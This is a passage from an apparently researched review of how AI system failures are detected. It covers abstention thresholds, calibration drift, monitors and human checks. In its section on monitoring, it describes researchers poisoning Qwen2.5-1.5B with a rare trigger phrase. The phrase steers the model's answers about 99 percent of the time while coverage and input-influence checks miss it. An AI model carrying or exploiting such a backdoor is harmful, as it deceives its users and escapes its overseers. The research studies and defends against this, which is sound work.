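Whether a model should decline to answer also depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score is p − 4 × (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 80 percent. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the threshold falls to 50 percent. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models may still fail to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues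 describe AbstentionBench, a 2025 test which showed that training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that engineers should count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and declines to answer or refers the case to a person. This makes sense only if engineers also count how often the system declines, since it could avoid every wrong answer by never answering. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was a crude version of this safeguard, but it depended on a list of organisms, not on an estimate of whether the advice was right.

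### Monitoring a system in use

Calibration and conformal prediction both rely on new cases resembling old ones. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, studied what happens when new cases differ from the old ones. They collected 30,066 Telegram messages about war from January to June 2026 and 36,642 Reddit posts about climate from 2017 to 2023. Their models had to predict from the text alone which messages people would forward most and which posts would get the most upvotes. The main model was a logistic regression that used short sequences of letters.

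They trained the models on an early period, set the conformal cut-off for 90 percent coverage, and tested them on later periods. The Telegram regression's coverage fell from 93 percent in January to 82 percent by May. They then repeated the test with five types of model, including a neural network and a logistic regression. Coverage for all five started between 92 and 95 percent and fell to between 80 and 83 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence that the problem is shared, because the same change in the world weakened the coverage guarantee by about the same amount for every type of model.

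Shakhovska and colleagues propose requiring a system to pass two checks. The first requires coverage of at least 88 percent. The second compares how much each input influences the model with a reference profile, and allows a difference of at most 0.20, where 0 means no difference. They define a system's *competence envelope* as the conditions under which it passes both checks. Each check caught problems that the other missed. For example, with only 300 training examples, the system passed the first check with 91 percent coverage but failed the second with a difference of 0.33.

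They also built a monitor that works without correct answers, which users rarely have in time. It combines three signals: how easily a separate classifier can tell new texts from old ones, how much the influence of the inputs has changed, and how uncertain the model is about new texts. As the models aged, their error rate rose from 13 to 35 percent on Telegram and from 15 to 35 percent on Reddit. The monitor's rank correlation with the error rate was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, where 1 would mean that it ranked the periods exactly by error rate.

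These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The Reddit test ran from 2019 to 2023, and a random ordering of five years would reach a rank correlation of 0.90 about 4 percent of the time. Errors also grew over the period, so they would have correlated with anything else that grew, including the date. The paper's claim that the monitor anticipates errors "up to six years ahead" is hard to reconcile with a five-year test.

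The monitor can also choose which texts a model should leave unanswered:

| Share of texts answered | Error rate, Telegram | Error rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 19% | 23% |

The paper's headline figure, a 28 percent cut in error, matches only the Reddit result with half the texts answered. Without the monitor, the model would get 320 of 1,000 posts wrong, while with it, the model answers 500 and gets 115 wrong. The 500 answers withheld include 205 errors and 295 correct answers, so someone has to handle many posts unnecessarily. The warning is still better than chance, because withholding half the answers at random would leave 160 errors.

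Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that some failures cannot be detected by any check of a model's outputs during testing. For example, two regressions can be identical except that one puts a large weight on an input that is zero in every test case. They give the same outputs in every test, so their accuracy, calibration and coverage are the same. In a simulation of this kind, one model was 82 percent accurate and the other 41 percent once the input was no longer zero. This is another case of underdetermination, which affects both regressions and neural networks.

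An auditor can find the hidden weight more easily in a regression, where she can read it in the equation, than in a language model. The researchers created a similar fault in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by adding a rare phrase to some of its training examples. The phrase could then steer the model's answer at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without the tampering. Coverage on ordinary texts barely changed, so it did not reveal the fault. The check on the influence of the inputs also missed it, because the researchers ran that check on texts that did not contain the phrase.

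The proposed limit of 0.20 would have been too high even for the readable Telegram model. A similar attack raised the share of messages it could steer from 28 to 88 percent, but the difference from the reference profile rose only from 0.10 to 0.18.

### A proof about "I don't know"

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, ask whether a system could ever answer every question and also detect its own mistakes. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the problem is to find how long each treatment should last to make the total time as short as possible. If a₂ is larger than a₁, she should receive only the second treatment, for 1/a₂ seconds.

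The difficulty is that a number can be described in many ways. "One half", "0.5" and a computer program that prints 0.4999… without end all describe the same number. Suppose both rates are given as programs that print digits, and the first million digits agree. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at the next digit, in which case only one treatment is right. A system that always answers has to stop reading at some point and choose.

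The paper proves several connected results about collections of problems like this one:

- If each problem comes in only one fixed wording, some program answers all of them correctly.
- A program that always answers, and accepts every equivalent wording, gives infinitely many wrong answers, however much time and memory it has.
- Detecting those wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the problems. A checker that uses randomness cannot be right with a probability above one half on every input.
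- For some questions, a program can give the right answer, but no program can give a logically correct explanation of it.
- A program with a time limit can always be trustworthy if it may say "I don't know". Whenever it says "I know", its answer and explanation are correct.

The authors assume that an AI is a computer program in the sense Alan Turing defined, that it must accept questions of any length, and that questions can use programs to describe numbers. They can construct questions that the AI answers wrongly, but these questions contain the AI's own code. Such a question is up to 3,300 characters longer than that code if it is written in MATLAB. For a language model with billions of weights, it would fill a library, although the authors say that shorter questions can also cause failures.

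These results describe the worst case, not how often it happens. The theorem allows for a checker that is right about nearly every question people ask. In the treatment example, the wrong choice may also do little harm. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.5000001, the slower treatment takes less than a millionth of a second longer.

The proof also doesn't separate AI from older software, because it applies to any program that accepts all these questions and always answers, whether the program consists of weights or rules. It doesn't apply to a bank's regression, which takes 12 numbers in a fixed format and never has to work out whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

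Bastounis and colleagues show that the trustworthy program needs its time limit. Given enough time, it will solve any problem that has a single correct answer, but no program can always tell in advance which problems those are. A user who receives "I don't know" after ten minutes therefore cannot generally tell whether another hour would have helped.

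## Whether people and outside checks catch the errors

Researchers tested the Epic sepsis model by comparing its old scores with patients' records. They did not need to look inside the model, and they could have tested a neural network the same way. Cases like this support the view that whether anyone detects a system's failures depends on the checks around it and little on its type. That view holds only if outside checks work on systems that nobody fully understands, and if people use those checks.

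### Trusting an output without following the steps

Durán (2026) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that people can have good reason to believe an output even if they can't follow how the system produced it. On his account, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. It must also tend to be right on suitable cases that nobody has run yet, so a good record so far isn't enough.

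Durán calls the evidence for this tendency *reliability indicators* and sorts them into three groups:

- technical performance, such as careful handling of data, tests of the outputs against observations, and a design that has worked well before
- scientific practice, meaning how well the builders have put established concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the system
- social assessment, in which other researchers try to replicate the results and ask whether they fit what the field already knows

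Biologists trust microscopes for similar reasons. The makers apply known laws of optics, trained observers know what to look for, and other biologists can dispute what an observer claims to have seen.

One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a program that searched biomedical data for drugs against COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Someone who wants transparency would examine the program's map of links between the drug and the proteins that help the virus enter cells. Durán would look for evidence outside the program, such as whether its search method had succeeded on similar problems.

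The indicators apply to older software too. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of faults in its program. According to Durán, it lacked thorough validation, adequate testing, and a backup mechanism to keep patients safe when the software failed. The machine displayed error messages, but they were often cryptic, and nobody had trained the operators properly to respond to them.

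Durán also describes a system that passed its technical tests but still didn't deserve trust. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and reported an area under the curve of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of faces correctly, but the area under the curve measures how well it ranked criminals above non-criminals. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

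Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing the network's labels, however accurate they are. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which nobody can infer from the shape of a mouth. A regression that used the distance between the eyes would have the same problem, so in this case the type of system makes no difference.

Durán adds that transparency would not have helped, because the network's inner workings show only how it produced the label. This argument seems hasty, because someone who learned that a label depended on the distance between a man's eyes would have a strong reason to reject it. Durán acknowledges in a note that supporters of explanation tools could reply along these lines.

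A larger difficulty is that he does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two careful reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same system. He also accepts that a reliable system is sometimes wrong, but most of the indicators concern the system as a whole and give no reason to doubt a particular output. The exception is checking whether an output fits what is already known in the field, which can give a doctor reason to doubt one diagnosis while still trusting the system in general.

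### Confirming a result by other means

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) wrote that nobody had yet established grounds for trusting a network's output directly that go beyond the network's past accuracy and don't depend on its inner logic. But he argued that scientists often don't need such grounds, because they use the output only to decide what to investigate and then justify their conclusions in some other way.

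His first example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected, but had only a vague idea how. A team trained a neural network to predict one algebraic property, called the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, so a connection probably existed. The team then measured how much the network's error changed with each geometric property, found the three that mattered most, and used them to write a conjecture.

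A proof of such a conjecture does not refer to the network. If the network had misled the mathematicians, they would have lost time but would not have accepted a false theorem.

Duede grants that opacity matters when people treat the output as the finding or base a serious decision on it, as with a medical diagnosis. The recruiter with a suitability score is in this position, unless she uses the score only to choose which recordings to watch. Even then, she would never discover a good candidate whom the system ranked too low for her to consider.

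Scientists face the same problem when they check only what a system has found. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) describe a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble space telescope. Volunteers, 11,482 in all, identified 1,488 asteroid trails in the images. Researchers used these to train an automatic classifier, which then found 2,487 new trails in the full archive. The scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, leaving out almost a third. But inspecting the detections could not reveal trails the classifier had missed. To estimate how many there were, someone would have to check a sample of images in which it had found nothing.

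### Images of black holes

Doboszewski and Elder's main case is the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide group of radio telescopes that together act like one telescope the size of the Earth. In 2019 the collaboration published the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87. Because the telescopes are few and far apart, many very different images fit their data. Researchers narrow these down with assumptions, for example that the image is smooth and its brightness is never negative.

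Analysis takes years. The 2019 image used data from 2017, and an image published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed this up, but no one can travel to a black hole to see whether the image is right. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an algorithm, whether or not it uses machine learning:

- Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
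- Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
- They test it on targets that they have already explored by other means.
- Its results agree with those of independent methods.

They think the conditions on training data, bias and testing are enough for new observations of a familiar black hole at a familiar resolution. For an unfamiliar black hole or resolution, researchers also need agreement between independent methods.

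A network that learned from simulated galaxies illustrates the danger of narrow training data. It could estimate the density of matter in its simulated universe to within 10 percent from a single galaxy. But when researchers trained it on galaxies from one simulation program, it failed on galaxies from another. Testing it only on more galaxies from the first program would not have revealed this failure.

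Agreement between methods is valuable only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two systems sort 1,000 scans into "healthy" and "diseased", and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will share about 10 errors. They will disagree on about 180 scans, and a doctor who checks those will find about 90 of each system's 100 errors. If one system learned from the other's labels, they may make the same 100 errors and never disagree.

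Doboszewski and Elder raise this problem with PRIMO, a machine learning method that produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how fine details tend to go with coarse ones, without using a neural network, and used this to add detail that the telescopes could not resolve. No independent method can confirm that detail. The simulations also relied on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the same 2017 data, so agreement with the earlier image is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescopes' actual resolution. Doboszewski and Elder find this version more trustworthy and say people should not rely on conclusions drawn from the extra detail.

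The opacity that worries them most arises in physics simulations, not machine learning. Physicists simulate hot plasma in a strong gravitational field to interpret observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. None of the simulations matches all the observations, and nearly all the main models get the variation in brightness wrong. The physicists could not tell whether the models leave out some physics, a measurement is wrong, or the error comes from the calculation.

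In this case the physicists could tell from observations that the simulations had failed, but they didn't understand why, and the simulations' opacity made the problem hard to fix. The simulations are conventional software, so this supports the claim that AI is not alone in having such problems.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that if researchers can establish the reliability of opaque methods in such a difficult field, they can probably do so in many others. Its targets are extremely distant, the physical conditions there are too extreme to observe anywhere else, and its theories rely on demanding and sometimes opaque simulations. But the field also has several teams of specialists, competing methods, and years to compare results before anyone acts on them. An employer that buys a tool to score applicants rarely has a second, independent way to score them.

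### Control over opaque systems

Anyone who holds that only the checks matter also assumes that people can run the same checks on any type of system. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti gives reasons to doubt this in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. He says that the better a method meets two conditions, the more control scientists have over it. The first, *tracking*, is that the method responds to the standards of the scientists' field. The second, *tracing*, is that someone can explain in the field's own terms how the method reached its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists have benchmarks for every step.

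Paul Humphreys argued that machine learning makes scientists less central to their own work. A neural network may represent an image or a tumour with features that match no human concept, and one feature may be spread over many parts of the network. If scientists cannot translate these features into their own terms, they cannot judge whether the network meets the standards of their field.

Ratti thinks this goes too far. Cancer biologists often want to know the mechanism of a disease, meaning which molecules act on which others. A large network cannot show them the mechanism, because they cannot match its parts to biological ones. But they may also want to sort tumours into types, and they can check the network's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements.

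He also points out that people make many of the decisions that shape a network, such as which training data to use and how to measure success. They can measure precision, the share of the network's positive labels that are right, or recall, the share of actual tumours that it finds. Their choice can affect which errors come to light. If developers favour precision, doctors will see fewer false alarms, but the network may miss more tumours. Further tests would expose the false alarms, whereas patients with missed tumours may go home without any tests.

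However, Ratti concludes that scientists have only partial control, because their tools also influence what they try to do. If networks are good at classifying tumours but reveal little about mechanisms, researchers may turn to questions about classification. The type of system affects both which checks people can run and which questions they ask. This is a serious objection to the view that only the checks matter, but it may apply less to a firm that scores job applicants, which may never have wanted an explanation of what makes a good employee.

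### Outputs that no outcome can confirm

People may be unable to check some outputs, whatever resources they have. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, distinguishes descriptive outputs from evaluative ones. If a camera system labels a man "solitary" and "loitering", a guard can check the footage, but the label "suspicious" adds a negative judgement that the guard cannot confirm from the footage alone. Robbins would restrict machines to descriptions, which people can verify if necessary, and leave the evaluation to a person who can be held responsible for it.

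*What machines shouldn't do* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that nobody can say how effective a machine is if its outputs are evaluations. Without a correct answer to compare the evaluations with, there is no error rate to calculate and no failure to detect.

This part of the argument applies equally to a regression that scores job candidates. If "suitable" has no agreed meaning beyond the judgement itself, replacing a neural network with a weighted sum won't let the firm check whether a score of 70 is correct. The paper's other objection, that contemporary AI cannot give the reasons that justify an evaluation, applies less to regression. A manager can see that each year of experience adds three points and argue that it should add one, even though she still can't measure whether the final score is right.

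But the claim that nobody can measure effectiveness is too broad, because many evaluative labels rest partly on facts. One of Robbins's examples is evaluating loan applications, and a bank can see whether a borrower repays. The Dutch officials could in principle have compared the label "suspicious" with the results of their investigations.

A firm could likewise define a suitable candidate as one who is still employed and meeting her targets after a year. Suppose it scores 1,000 applicants, hires the top 100, and finds that 80 of them meet this standard. It then knows that 80 percent of the system's recommendations were right, but not how many of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. If the firm also hired 50 of those 900 at random and 25 did well, it could estimate that the system had rejected about 450 good candidates, give or take 125. Few firms would hire people they expect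 to do badly just to test a score, but those that did could test a regression or a neural network in the same way.

The firm would then be measuring how well the system predicts retention and performance against targets. It would still have to decide whether those outcomes are good measures of a good employee, as the hospitals had to decide whether cost was a good measure of health.

### Whether people notice a model's mistakes

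Outside checks often rely on someone noticing that an output looks wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do this better when they can see how a model works. The models were linear regressions, so the results show how people deal with one of the older systems.

In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its size and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. In the first experiment, some people had help from a model that used all eight facts, others had one that used only size and number of bathrooms, and another group had no model. Some of those with a model could see its weights, such as 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. With one exception, the researchers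 chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded price, so that differences in people's answers would come from how the model was presented.

After practising on ten flats with feedback, participants estimated the prices of twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two were unusual one-bedroom flats. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, it overestimated both prices.

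People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so they did understand it. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary flats than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The later experiments repeated the test with some changes:

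| Experiment | People | Change | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before seeing the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about unusual flats | smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

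The effect was modest. In the fourth experiment, the test statistics for people who got no warning imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between those who could see the weights and those who could not. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who could not see the weights would give the lower, more sensible price about 60 percent of the time.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Participants in the first two experiments may also have anchored on their guess of the model's prediction, which was higher if they understood the model well. But the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where participants didn't make this guess, so anchoring on it can't be the whole explanation.

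These results weaken the claim that users of older systems can protect themselves by being more careful with outliers. The screen showed the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and people don't need statistical training to recognize that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom flat. Yet people corrected the price more when they saw a message that the combination was unusual, which suggests that some had missed it.

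But the message also shows an advantage of regression, because a measure like leverage could trigger such a warning automatically. If a neural network fails on a routine scan, the hospital can't use a measure of how unusual the scan is to decide where to put the warning.

Readable weights also helped the researchers identify flats the model would misprice, because they could see how much it added for each bathroom. They say that finding such cases would have been harder with an opaque model. But seeing the weights made people who priced one flat after another less likely to correct the model's mistakes. An auditor may therefore need to see a model's equation, while a daily user may be better off with a short warning.

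Encouraging people to overrule a model can also make their estimates worse. On ordinary flats in the first two experiments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its prediction. On the flat with two bathrooms, the only unusual one with a real sale price, people without a model made the best estimates. A general warning to be sceptical could therefore do more harm than good if unusual flats are rare.

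The participants were not estate agents, nothing important depended on their answers, and the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. The researchers also measured how far people moved from the model's price, not how many noticed a mistake, so the results are hard to compare with the 1992 flight-simulator study, which counted the pilots who followed a checklist's wrong advice. To turn people's prices for the flats into a detection rate, someone would have to decide how many dollars below the model's price counts as noticing.

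Both studies show that people can miss the errors of older systems even when the evidence is in front of them. Neither study used a language model, so they cannot show whether people would miss more of a language model's errors. People might, if Schneier and Sanders are right that those errors follow unfamiliar patterns. A fair test would give people the same wrong answers from a regression and from a language model and count how many they rejected from each.

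In the third experiment, some participants saw the eight-input model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model". They followed the predictions as closely as participants who saw the "Model" label, so the label seems to have mattered little. But a language model would also have explained in fluent prose why a third bathroom adds 350,000 dollars, and the experiment didn't test whether people could resist such an explanation.
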